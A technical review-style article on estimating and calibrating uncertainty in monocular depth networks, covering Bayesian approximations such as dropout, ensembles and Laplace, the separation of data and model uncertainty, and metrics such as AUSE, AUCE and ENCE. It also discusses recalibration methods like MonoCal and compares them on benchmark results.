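In each training step, the program draws a random number ε for each weight and sets the weight to m + sε, where m and s are its current mean and standard deviation. It then predicts depths, computes the loss and adjusts every m and s to reduce it. Having both m and s for each weight doubles the number of values to learn, and the random draws make the loss noisy. Valdenegro-Toro reports that the basic method fails on large models because the loss grows without limit. Flipout, a refinement, steadies training by giving each image in a batch its own random perturbation of the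 weights.

*Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (Rodríguez-Puigvert, Martínez-Cantín and Civera, 2021) mentions another problem, the soap-bubble effect. With a million independent Gaussian weights of equal spread, nearly every sampled network lies about 1,000 standard deviations from the centre, so hardly any resembles the best one.

**Monte Carlo dropout** is a special case that requires almost no new methods. Dropout is a common training technique that randomly switches off each unit of a layer with a fixed probability, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights amounts to variational inference. The corresponding q is unusual in that the weights leading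 out of a unit either have their learned values or are all zero.

To sample from q, one leaves dropout on, runs the same image through the network T times, and takes the mean and variance of the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani tested this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa. Far beyond the training period, a network with ordinary dropout predicted an absurd value and gave no indication of uncertainty. The prediction with Monte Carlo dropout was also absurd, but the outputs varied widely between runs.

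Dropout's main weakness is that the engineer chooses the dropout rate, which does not fall as training data accumulate. In a small regression test on a noisy sine curve, Valdenegro-Toro found that the spread of predictions across dropout runs hardly changed with the size of the training set, although it did shrink with more data in a classification test.

**Deep ensembles** consist of several networks, often five, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Training leads each network to a different solution of similar quality, and the disagreement between them measures model uncertainty. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues note that the members are not true draws from the posterior, since each is the end point of an optimisation. This helps in practice, because no computation is wasted on poor settings of the weights. Memory use grows in proportion to the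 number of members, whereas dropout needs only one network. An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. If five networks all learn from the same roads that obstacles have a dark lower edge, they may all miss a fridge that lacks one.

**The Laplace approximation** (named after the same mathematician as the Laplace loss, but otherwise unrelated) starts from one trained network. Near the trained weights w*, it treats the logarithm of the posterior as a downward-opening parabola:

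log p(w | D) ≈ log p(w* | D) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H holds the curvatures. Approximating the logarithm of the probability by a parabola makes the probability itself a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. The Gaussian is narrow where a small change in a weight spoils the fit, because the curvature is high there, and wide where the weight hardly matters. For a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so users often apply the method only to the last layer, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) does. The method describes only the region around one solution, so it cannot represent the distinct solutions that an ensemble finds.

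Evidential regression is an alternative that needs less computation because it avoids sampling. In the version in *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling*, the network outputs a depth and three other numbers, α, β and κ, in one pass. The data variance is β / (α − 1), and the model variance is the same quantity divided by κ. But κ is also a learned output, so this model variance, like a learned scale, may not be valid in unfamiliar scenes.

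### Adding the two parts

Whatever the method, the result is a set of networks or runs, each with its own mean μ and variance σ² for a pixel. For one fixed setting of the weights, the average of y² is σ² + μ². Averaging over settings and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the total variance:

Var(y) = E[σ²] + E[μ²] − (E[μ])² = E[σ²] + Var(μ)

The first term of the final expression is the average of the predicted variances, which measures data uncertainty. The second is the variance of the predicted depths, which measures model uncertainty.

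Suppose five networks predict 18, 19, 20, 21 and 27 m for the same pixel, each with a data variance of 4 m². The mean is 21 m. The squared differences from it are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, which average 10 m². Adding the data variance gives a total variance of 14 m², or a standard deviation of 3.7 m. A single network would give a standard deviation of only 2 m. With the 0.1% collision threshold used earlier, the total standard deviation raises the safety margin from 6.2 to 11.6 m.

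With only five networks, the result depends heavily on each of them. Without the one that predicts 27 m, the mean falls to 19.5 m and the total standard deviation to 2.3 m. Some formulas divide by four instead of five to correct for the small sample, which raises the model variance to 12.5 m².

A Laplace distribution with scale b has variance 2b². Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues train with a Laplace loss but add b² to the sum, so they count only half of the data variance.

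### Kendall and Gal's experiment

Kendall and Gal combined the two parts of uncertainty for depth in 2017. They gave a DenseNet with dropout after every convolutional layer a second output for the error scale, and ran it 50 times per image. To check that the two parts behaved as defined, they trained the network on a quarter, half and all of Make3D's 400 training images and tested it on Make3D and on the indoor scenes of NYU Depth V2.

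| Training images | Test images | Root-mean-square error | Data variance | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYU Depth V2 | not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYU Depth V2 | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

As the training set grew fourfold, the model variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78 while the data variance stayed near 0.5. When the fully trained network was tested on indoor instead of outdoor scenes, its model variance rose by 75% and its data variance fell slightly. A system that relied on the data variance alone would have had no warning that the scenes were unfamiliar.

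However, the table shows that training on more outdoor photographs cut the model variance on indoor scenes from 15.0 to 4.87, although the network had still seen no indoor scenes. That is lower than the 7.73 that the network trained on a quarter of the photographs gave for familiar outdoor scenes. No fixed threshold on model variance could therefore have identified the unfamiliar images for both networks. It is also unclear whether the variances are the right size. If they are in square metres, which Kendall and Gal do not specify, the fully trained network's total variance on Make3D is about 3.3, while its mean squared error is 15.

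The maps of individual images fit the definitions better. Data uncertainty was high at large distances, on reflective surfaces and along the outlines of objects. Model uncertainty was high for things that were rare in training, such as people in the indoor scenes. (On Make3D, which has no depth labels beyond 70 m, those far regions dominated it.)

Estimating data uncertainty added almost nothing to the running time. Fifty dropout runs often made the network 50 times slower, which would raise the time per image from 150 milliseconds to 7.5 seconds.

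Kendall and Gal then modelled only one kind of uncertainty at a time and gradually removed the least certain pixels. Accuracy on the remaining pixels improved by nearly the same amount with either kind. They concluded that a network that models only one kind partly compensates for the missing one. An engineer who only wants to rank pixels can therefore use either estimate, but the similar results raise the question of whether the two estimates measure different things.

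### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

The formula for total variance always yields two numbers, but it does not guarantee that the first responds only to noise in the data and the second only to gaps in training. Most tests of this come from image classification, which usually uses class probabilities and entropy (a measure of how spread out those probabilities are) instead of means and variances. These tests therefore provide only indirect evidence about depth.

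Mucsányi and colleagues compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods that can give separate estimates of data and model uncertainty, images with high data uncertainty also tended to have high model uncertainty, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. The researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas used to split the uncertainty.

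de Jong and colleagues reject correlation as a test. If blurred images really are rare in training, a correct pair of estimates must rise together. They changed one cause at a time instead. Shrinking the training set to as little as 1% should raise only model uncertainty, and shuffling a growing share of the labels should raise only data uncertainty. They tested four approximations on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity.

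The method closest to Kendall and Gal's variance split separated the two uncertainties poorly, since its model uncertainty rose with label noise (a correlation above 0.7). A split based on entropy did better, but its data uncertainty still changed with the size of the training set. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet succeeded only for model uncertainty, which followed the amount of training data and barely reacted to label noise (a correlation of 0.015). Its data uncertainty reacted strongly to both. When the ensemble members started from the same pretrained weights, the ensemble almost completely failed to separate the two uncertainties. This is a concern for depth because many depth networks start from an encoder pretrained on other images.

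There is less evidence from regression. Kendall and Gal effectively ran the first of these two experiments on Make3D, with a favourable result, but they did not run the second, with noisier depth labels. *HybridFlow* (2025) found that the standard Gaussian loss linked the two estimates on several regression datasets, most clearly on one about building energy efficiency, and proposed a different model that weakened the link.

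Other designs do better by their own measures. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each uncertainty separate parameters and trains one on prediction error and the other on disagreement among human labellers. This substantially reduced the correlation between them on five benchmarks. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports correlations below 0.1 for object detectors. A low correlation is weak evidence by itself, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated. But the same paper also reports that data uncertainty was higher for poorly located objects and that model uncertainty fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the detectors grew larger.

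The most direct way to separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty is to see which uncertainty more data removes. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) collects more data wherever uncertainty is high, retrains the model and repeats. Uncertainty that disappears came from the model, and the rest came from the data. This method suits a simulation that can produce new data on demand better than a car that has just encountered something unfamiliar.

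*Position* (2025), by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, recommends starting from the task and choosing whatever estimate serves it, without insisting on the labels. That advice seems right for a braking decision, which doesn't depend on where each part of the spread came from. The split matters more to developers, who need to know whether more training images would help.

### When one Gaussian is the wrong shape

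The total variance can be correct and still misleading. The earlier pixel has a 30% chance of being at 10 m and a 70% chance of being at 40 m. A Gaussian with the correct mean (31 m) and variance (189 m²) assigns only about 6% of its probability to depths within a metre of 10 m or 40 m.

An ensemble does not fix this, and it can also confuse data uncertainty with model uncertainty. If every member predicts 31 m with a variance of 189 m², the formula correctly labels all of that variance data uncertainty. But members trained with an absolute error may each predict the depth of just one surface. If three out of ten predict 10 m and seven predict 40 m, each with little predicted variance, the formula labels the same 189 m² model uncertainty, although more training images would not remove it. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes the general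 point that variances are an incomplete summary when the distribution of outcomes has several peaks, and adds a split based on entropy.

Yang and colleagues divide the range of depths into 64 bins and have the network output a score for each, which avoids assuming a shape for the depth distribution. The bins have equal width in the logarithm of depth, so on KITTI, with a range of 1 to 80 m, each starts about 7% deeper than the one before. A bin is 0.7 m wide near 10 m and 2.8 m wide near 40 m. Using 32 bins raised the relative error from 8.6% to 9.3%, and using 128 made almost no difference.

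Yang and colleagues trained the network as 64 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each depth bin. They found that the more obvious approach, a single classifier that picks one of 64 classes, made some confident mistakes, so the pixels with the lowest stated uncertainty were not the most accurate. In their method, the target is 1 for the bin that contains the true depth and declines smoothly on both sides, staying above 0.5 for bins within 25% of the true depth. Training therefore penalizes small errors less than large ones. After training, a softmax function converts the 64 scores into probabilities that sum to one.

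A planner can use the resulting distribution to find the expected depth, the separate peaks, or the chance that something is closer than the stopping distance. Yang and colleagues mostly summarise the distribution by its entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of bin k. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the bins are, so an even split between two neighbouring bins has the same entropy as an even split between 10 and 40 m, though only the second matters for braking.

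The conversion to probabilities also favours the likelier surface, because softmax normalises the odds from each yes-or-no classifier, p / (1 − p), rather than the probabilities themselves. Even with perfect classifiers, the 30% chance of the near surface would come out at about 20%. The peaks are in the right places, but their heights need checking against data before a planner relies on them.

To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues sorted pixels from most to least certain and tracked the relative error as they included more of them. On KITTI, the area under this curve, where lower is better, was 4.17 for the binned version of the network and 4.38 for the Gaussian version. On NYU Depth V2, it was 10.28 for the binned version and 10.94 for the Gaussian. The Gaussian version with dropout did better than the binned version when the researchers measured root-mean-square error instead, but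 it took 467 milliseconds per KITTI image, compared with 74 for the binned version.

They also built a 3D map from a KITTI drive. Leaving out the least certain fifth of the pixels raised the share of correct map cells from 88.3% to 89.9% and cut memory use by a quarter, because depth estimates that fall between two surfaces tend to leave false streaks in the map.

Bins describe only data uncertainty, since the network's weights are still fixed. Adding dropout improved the NYU result to 9.39 but slightly worsened the KITTI result, where the test and training scenes are very similar.

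A mixture density network reaches the same goal with fewer outputs. In the version by Bian and colleagues, each pixel gets four candidate depths, each with its own scale and a weight πₖ, and the weights sum to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the combined density, −log Σ πₖ pₖ(y), where pₖ is the Gaussian or Laplace density of candidate k. One candidate near the true depth is enough to keep the loss low, so the candidates can fit different surfaces. To give a single depth, the program picks the candidate where the combined density is highest rather than averaging them. It may therefore place an uncertain pixel on the wrong surface, but not between two surfaces. The additional outputs slowed DA3 only from about 37 to 33 frames per second.

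Weights that sum to one suit a pixel at the edge of a car, where only one of the two depths is correct, but not a pixel on a glass door, where both are. For transparent objects, Bian and colleagues let each weight vary independently between 0 and 1, so that several surfaces can be present at once. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) treats predicting these multiple depths as a separate task, in which the network must list the depth of every boundary between two materials along a pixel's line of sight. *SeeGroup* (2026) lets the network output the depths in any order. A long list of depths for such a pixel does not indicate uncertainty, and a robot arm reaching for a cup behind the glass needs all of them.

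## How can one tell whether a stated uncertainty is right?

Evaluators can compare a network's stated uncertainties with its actual errors on a test set with measured depths. They pool many pixels because one pixel is weak evidence. A standard deviation of 2 m is compatible with an error of 10 cm or 4 m. With many pixels, they can check whether the uncertainties rank the pixels correctly, so that errors tend to be larger where uncertainty is higher, and whether the uncertainties match the size of the errors overall.

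An estimate can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a network's errors at four pixels are 1, 2, 3 and 4 m, and its stated standard deviations are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m. The standard deviations rank the errors perfectly, but each is half the size of the error. Similarly, the uncertainties from Kendall and Gal's network on Make3D ranked the pixels usefully but were apparently too small.

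### Ranking the pixels

Sparsification is the usual test of how well the stated uncertainties rank pixels by error. Evaluators remove pixels a few at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and recompute the average error of those that remain. If the ranking is good, this average falls steadily. They then repeat the procedure, removing the pixels with the largest actual errors first, which gives the lowest average error at each step that any ranking of that depth map could produce.

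Each depth map has its own ideal curve, so the raw curves of two networks are not comparable. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues, 2018) therefore subtracts the ideal curve from the actual one and uses the area under the difference as a score, called the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). The paper's networks estimated how pixels move between video frames, but the same method applies directly to depth.

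Suppose the network in the example confuses its two worst pixels, so that the stated values are 0.5, 1, 2 and 1.5 m. It then loses the pixel with the 3 m error before the one with the 4 m error:

| Pixels removed | Mean error, ideal order | Mean error, network's order | Expected mean error, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 m | 2.50 m | 2.50 m |
| 1 | 2.00 m | 2.33 m | 2.50 m |
| 2 | 1.50 m | 1.50 m | 2.50 m |
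| 3 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 2.50 m |

Averaged over the four rows, the network's order is 0.08 m worse than the ideal order (its AUSE) and 0.67 m better than random removal (its AURG, the area under the random gain). A perfect AUSE is zero, and a higher AURG is better. For a given depth map, the two add up to a fixed total, the gap between random and ideal removal (here 0.75 m).

In *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) applied both scores to depth networks, removing 2% of each image's pixels per step. How the methods compared depended on the error measure. Two methods tied at an AUSE of 0.022 for relative error but scored 0.94 and 1.68 for root-mean-square error. Some methods had a negative AURG, meaning that removing the pixels they marked as most uncertain raised the average error of the rest.

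AUSE also depends on how accurate the depth map is. If all four errors in the example were half as large, the AUSE would halve too, but the ranking would be the same. In *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023) therefore prefer Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They compared one of their networks with an existing network, LDU. The two had nearly equal correlations, 0.68 and 0.67 on KITTI and 0.31 for both on NYU Depth V2. But their network had the lower AUSE on KITTI, where its depths were more accurate than LDU's, and the higher AUSE on NYU, where its depths were less accurate.

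Stated uncertainty can rank pixels by error well on average but still fail on some images. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, tested seven models, including VGGT, that reconstruct scenes from several images. Across 168 combinations of model, dataset and output, the median rank correlation within an image was 0.43, and 166 combinations passed a lenient threshold of 0.10. But in half of the combinations, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of the images, meaning that the pixels the model was more certain about tended to have larger errors.

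AUSE, AURG and the rank correlation depend on how the uncertainty orders the pixels, not on its size. Dividing every standard deviation by ten preserves that order, so all three scores stay the same.

### Counting how often intervals contain the truth

Interval coverage tests size. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interval that should contain the true depth with probability p is

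μ ± Φ⁻¹((p + 1)/2) · σ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The multiplier of σ is 0.67 for a 50% interval and 1.64 for a 90% interval. Evaluators count the share p̂ of pixels whose true depth falls inside the interval and compare it with p. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2020), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, do this for 100 values of p between 0 and 1. The area under the curve of |p − p̂| is the AUCE, the area under the calibration error curve.

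If the intervals never contain the truth, p̂ is zero at every level, and the AUCE is the area under the line p from 0 to 1, which is 0.5. Intervals so wide that they always contain the truth also score 0.5, the area under 1 − p. This is the worst possible score, and a perfect score is zero. In the four-pixel example, every error is exactly two stated standard deviations, so only intervals above about the 95% level contain the truth. The AUCE is therefore 0.46, even though the AUSE is zero.

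Real errors vary more than that. If they follow a Gaussian whose standard deviation is twice the stated one, 90% intervals contain the truth 59% of the time and the AUCE is 0.20. If the stated standard deviation is instead twice the correct one, the AUCE is also 0.20, but 90% intervals contain the truth 99.9% of the time. Because AUCE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the stated uncertainty is too small or too large. The difference matters a great deal in driving, so evaluators need to look at the coverage as well as the AUCE.

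A more serious weakness is that coverage is averaged over all pixels. If the 90% intervals contain the truth at 80% of near pixels and 100% of equally many far ones, the overall coverage is still exactly 90%. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) give an extreme case in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. The true value y is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the model always predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on zero, with width |z|, where z is another standard Gaussian draw independent of y. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians follows a Cauchy distribution of width one, so intervals at every confidence level contain y exactly as often as they should, even though the stated uncertainty is random noise.

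Levi and colleagues' alternative is to sort the predictions by stated uncertainty, divide them into bins of equal count and compare the two sides within each bin. The expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, is the average over bins of

|RMV − RMSE| / RMV

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error in the bin and RMV is the square root of its mean stated variance. The four-pixel example scores 1, or 100%, because the error in any bin is twice the stated value. A network that gives every pixel the same, correct average uncertainty would score zero without distinguishing any pixels, so Levi and colleagues also report how much the stated values vary. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) presents ENCE as a response to the flaw in AUCE.

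Grouping pixels by stated uncertainty can also hide errors in that uncertainty. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, distinguishes consistency, meaning that the stated uncertainty is the right size at every level, from adaptivity, meaning that it is the right size for every kind of input. Among pixels with a stated uncertainty of 1 m, the near ones might have larger errors than that figure implies and the far ones smaller errors. ENCE would not detect this unless the evaluator formed the bins by depth.

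With so many scores available, researchers can choose one that makes their method look good. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared 13 scores on 26 datasets and found that the scores often gave conflicting results for the same predictions. The researchers judged ENCE and a score that combines coverage with interval width to be the most dependable. An earlier comparison they cite favoured a coverage-based score, but it tested only four scores on four synthetic datasets.

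Scoring a stated uncertainty by its distance from the absolute error rewards overconfidence. *MonoProb* (Marsal, Chabot and colleagues, 2023) introduced a self-supervised depth network that outputs a standard deviation in metres. It scored this uncertainty by its average distance from the absolute error, divided by the true depth, and by the root-mean-square distance in metres. Absolute errors are skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, the average distance is smallest when the stated value is 0.67 m, and the root-mean-square distance is smallest when it is 0.80 m. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (Kim and Huang, 2026) used measured depths to correct the size of MonoProb's uncertainty, and both scores became about 30% worse.

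### How wrong the size is in practice

Researchers had mostly evaluated the uncertainty estimates of self-supervised depth networks by ranking. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis, 2025) did compare error and uncertainty bin by bin, but Kim and Huang point out that it first rescaled both to a common range, which discards their original sizes. In November 2026 Kim and Huang directly measured whether the size of the stated uncertainty was right for 17 estimates on KITTI. At each pixel they divided the absolute error by the stated standard deviation. They then took the median over all pixels and divided it by 0.6745, because half of all Gaussian errors are smaller than 0.6745 standard deviations. The result is 1 if the stated values are the right size and 2 if they are half as large as they should be.

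Every estimate got the size of the uncertainty wrong, with ratios of actual error to stated uncertainty from about 0.6 to 6. MonoProb's ratio was 1.94 overall and about 3 in the nearest of 20 depth ranges. If the errors were Gaussian, its 90% intervals would contain the true depth about 60% of the time overall and 42% of the time at close range, where a car has the least time to react.

The self-supervised loss does not compare the uncertainty with the error in depth, so nothing sets the uncertainty's size in metres. Training on measured depths does not solve the problem, because some of the 17 estimates came from systems trained that way. In Deng and colleagues' audit, the stated uncertainty was off by a factor of 2.4 for the typical combination of model and dataset. The models trained on measured depths were consistently overconfident, most of all where their confidence was highest.

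Levi and colleagues suggest that stated uncertainties can be too small partly because a network fits its training images more closely than new ones, and so learns uncertainties that match the smaller training errors. Deng and colleagues tested this on DUSt3R by training a new confidence output until it reached the optimum of its loss. The stated uncertainties were then the right size on the training frames but too small on held-out frames, so longer training would not have helped. Other designs fail in other ways. Marigold, a single-image model, produces different depth maps from different random starts. When 90% intervals were based on the spread of ten of these maps, they contained the true depth at only 17 to 41% of pixels. UniDepth v2 predicts its own error directly, and those predictions were 3 to 34 times too large.

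### Correcting the size without measured depths

The standard repair, called recalibration, multiplies every stated standard deviation by one constant s. Levi and colleagues choose the s that minimises the Gaussian loss on labelled images kept out of training. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s² = average of (error / σ)²

In the four-pixel example, s is 2 and the correction is exact. It doesn't change the depths or the ranking. But the right constant differs between networks and datasets, so engineers have to measure it where they will use the network. That requires measured depths, and developers often choose self-supervised training because they have none.

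Kim and Huang measure the constant with stereo pairs instead. Semi-global matching, a classical algorithm, finds each pixel's counterpart in the second image and computes a depth from the shift. They rescale this depth to match the network's median for the image and use the difference between the two depths in place of the true error. To get the constant, they divide this difference by σ at each pixel, take the median, and again divide by 0.6745. Stereo matching also makes mistakes, but the method works if the typical difference is as large as the typical error. Once the constant is known, the network needs only a single image.

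For MonoProb, the stereo constant from 326 validation images was about 2.0, and the constant from laser measurements was 2.15. On separate test images, the stereo constant lowered the ratio from 1.94 to 0.96, and the laser constant lowered it to 0.90. The two constants agreed within a factor of 1.08 for all but one of the 17 estimates, which came from a version of the mapping system OKVIS2-X trained on indoor scenes. The method also shrinks uncertainties that are too large. For another version of OKVIS2-X, it raised the ratio from 0.66 to 0.99.

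The evidence outside KITTI is weaker. On two other driving datasets, Argoverse 1 and DrivingStereo, the stereo and laser constants agreed less well, and neither constant gave MonoProb a ratio of 1. Kim and Huang suspect that errors in the stereo depths are the cause, since semi-global matching makes about three times as many errors on DrivingStereo as on KITTI. A third dataset, nuScenes, has no stereo pairs, and reusing the KITTI constant there gave a ratio of 1.4.

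Kim and Huang also applied the usual median scaling to each depth map before evaluating it, so a correct ratio covers errors in the shape of the scene but not a misjudged overall scale. Misjudged scale caused most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues counted in models that predict metres.

### What one constant cannot fix

A constant scales the uncertainty of near and far pixels equally. Tripling MonoProb's uncertainty would correct the nearest range but make the values at middle distances too large. Kim and Huang's constant of about 2.0 is a compromise that leaves a ratio of about 1.5 at close range. A constant also cannot change how error grows with stated uncertainty. Where MonoProb's stated uncertainty is ten times higher, its error is only 5.5 times larger.

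Deng and colleagues replace the constant with a power law, σ′ = eᶜσᵇ, with c and b fitted to measured depths. An exponent b below 1 multiplies small uncertainties by a larger factor than large ones but preserves their ranking. In their audit, this reduced the typical mismatch from 2.4 to about 1.1 on new scenes from the same dataset, and to 1.35 when c and b came from other datasets. But the 90% intervals contained 85 to 95% of measured depths in only about a third of the new scenes. Fitting a constant to each scene's own measured depths raised that share to 87%, but a system in use has no such measurements.

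Any correction that depends only on the stated uncertainty treats a near pixel and a far pixel identically if they have the same σ. Kim and Huang tried a separate constant for each level of uncertainty, which almost removed the mismatch across levels but left most of the mismatch across depths.

Their own solution, MonoCal, retrains the uncertainty. In the Gaussian loss, they replace the measured depth with the depth from MonoViT, a second self-supervised network with a different architecture. This term adjusts only σ, so the network learns to predict high uncertainty where the two depths differ, since at least one of them must be wrong there. The disagreement indicates where errors are large but not how large, because the depths from two self-supervised networks are closer to each other than either is to the laser measurements. The stereo constant then sets the size.

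The table gives MonoProb's results on KITTI. The consistency error is the average distance of the ratio from 1 over 20 bins of stated uncertainty. The depth error is the same average over 20 bins of true depth, with the best possible constant applied.

| Uncertainty | Ratio, median | Ratio, root mean square | Consistency error | Depth error | AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoProb as released | 1.94 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.034 |
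| With laser constant | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| With stereo constant | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| MonoCal | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

At close range, MonoCal's ratio is 0.96 instead of about 3, and the depth maps are as accurate as before. Surprisingly, training with the second network improved consistency more than training with the laser, which gave an error of 0.18 in the same procedure.

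The root-mean-square ratio is less favourable, with MonoCal's uncertainties about 1.4 times too large, and the disagreement step made them worse than the stereo constant alone. Kim and Huang trust the median more because a few extreme pixels can dominate a root mean square. But both ratios would be 1 if the errors followed the stated Gaussians, so the fit is still imperfect. The gains also vary between networks. Both mismatches shrank for Monodepth2 and Lite-Mono, but only the consistency error shrank for MonoViT, which had a different partner. AUSE worsened by 2 to 9% across all three networks.

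Like an ensemble, this method cannot detect a mistake that both networks make. If both miss the same obstacle, both will predict the depth of the road behind it. The retrained uncertainty stays low there, and multiplying it by a constant chosen for typical pixels does not make it large enough. A different architecture helps only to the extent that the two networks fail in different places.

### Matching the test to the use

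Discarding a fixed share of the pixels requires only that the uncertainties rank them well. Yang and colleagues dropped the least certain fifth of the pixels from their 3D map, and they would have dropped the same ones if every uncertainty had been ten times too small. Deng and colleagues note that several reconstruction programs instead keep only points above a set confidence. This works reliably only if the same confidence means the same error in every image.

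An uncertainty must be the right size if it is used to compute a risk or to combine depth with other sensors according to their variances. In the earlier braking example, a car that accepted a 0.1% risk kept a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. If it used MonoProb's uncertainties as released, and the errors were Gaussian, the actual risk would be about 5.5%, and about 15% at close range, but AUSE would not show this.

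Even a correct standard deviation does not guarantee a correct risk, because rare errors depend on the tails of the distribution. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with the stated standard deviation, the chance of an overestimate beyond 3.09 standard deviations is 0.6%, six times the chance under a Gaussian. AUCE barely reflects such cases, since it gives the 99.8% interval no more weight than the 50% one. Checking a 0.1% risk directly takes a lot of data. The pixels of one scene share a camera, a range of depths and often the same mistake, so Deng and colleagues treat scenes rather than pixels as independent evidence. Kim and Huang tested on 326 images. Even if each image were an independent trial, a system with a true risk of 0.1% would fail on average only once in about three test sets of that size.

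## Which Bayesian approximation works best for depth, and what does it cost?

The best choice depends mainly on the training signal. In networks trained on measured depths, deep ensembles are best at ranking predictions by their error, and Monte Carlo dropout comes close while using a fraction of the memory. In self-supervised networks, both methods can do no better than chance, and a network that predicts its own error in a single pass usually beats them.

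Most of the evidence comes from two benchmark studies, one by Poggi and colleagues (2020) and one by Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues (2021, in print 2022). Both used small convolutional networks that are far less accurate than the large models of 2025 and 2026, so their comparisons between methods remain more useful than their error figures.

### Dropout placement with measured depths

Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues used the same network design for ensembles and dropout. Its encoder reduces the image to increasingly coarse features, which its decoder expands into a depth and an error scale for each pixel. They trained this design many times with the Laplace loss for ensembles, but only once for dropout, where they ran the trained network up to 64 times per image. For both methods, they calculated uncertainty by combining the spread of the predicted depths with the predicted error scale.

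They trained and tested on two indoor datasets. SceneNet RGB-D contains computer-generated rooms, with 210,000 training images from 700 scenes and 90,000 test images from 300 others. They also used 36,253 training images and the standard 654 test images from NYU Depth V2.

In theory, dropout should follow every layer, but this made the predicted depths considerably worse. The researchers therefore tried dropout in all encoder layers, only the first encoder layer or only the last, and in all decoder layers, only the first two or only the last. On NYU, they compared dropout in the whole encoder, the whole decoder and both. They tested each placement with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.5.

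| Method | SceneNet: relative error | SceneNet: AUSE | SceneNet: AUCE | NYU: relative error | NYU: AUSE | NYU: AUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder dropout, rate 0.3 | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.494 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.144 |
| Encoder dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.483 | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.138 |
| Decoder dropout, rate 0.3 | 0.132 | 0.127 | 0.492 | 0.157 | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| Decoder dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.490 | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
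| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 0.084 | 0.482 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.130 |

The ensemble had 18 members on SceneNet and 24 on NYU. Its uncertainty estimates ranked errors best on both datasets, with the lowest AUSE, although encoder dropout gave slightly more accurate depths on SceneNet.

Earlier depth studies, including one by Poggi and colleagues, had usually put dropout in the decoder. On SceneNet, dropout throughout the encoder was clearly better, with an AUSE just under 0.10, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for every other placement. More accurate depths cannot explain this gap, although they lower AUSE by themselves. At a dropout rate of 0.3, encoder dropout gave a root-mean-square error only 6% lower than decoder dropout, but an AUSE 22% lower.

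Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues attribute the advantage of encoder dropout to variation in the features. Dropout in the encoder changes the features from run to run, so the runs can represent different interpretations of the image. With dropout only in the decoder, every run uses the same features and differs only in how it turns them into depth. The single-layer results partly fit this explanation. Dropout near the narrow point between encoder and decoder produced runs that hardly differed. However, no experiment isolated the mechanism, and whole-encoder dropout also affects more layers than the single-layer versions.

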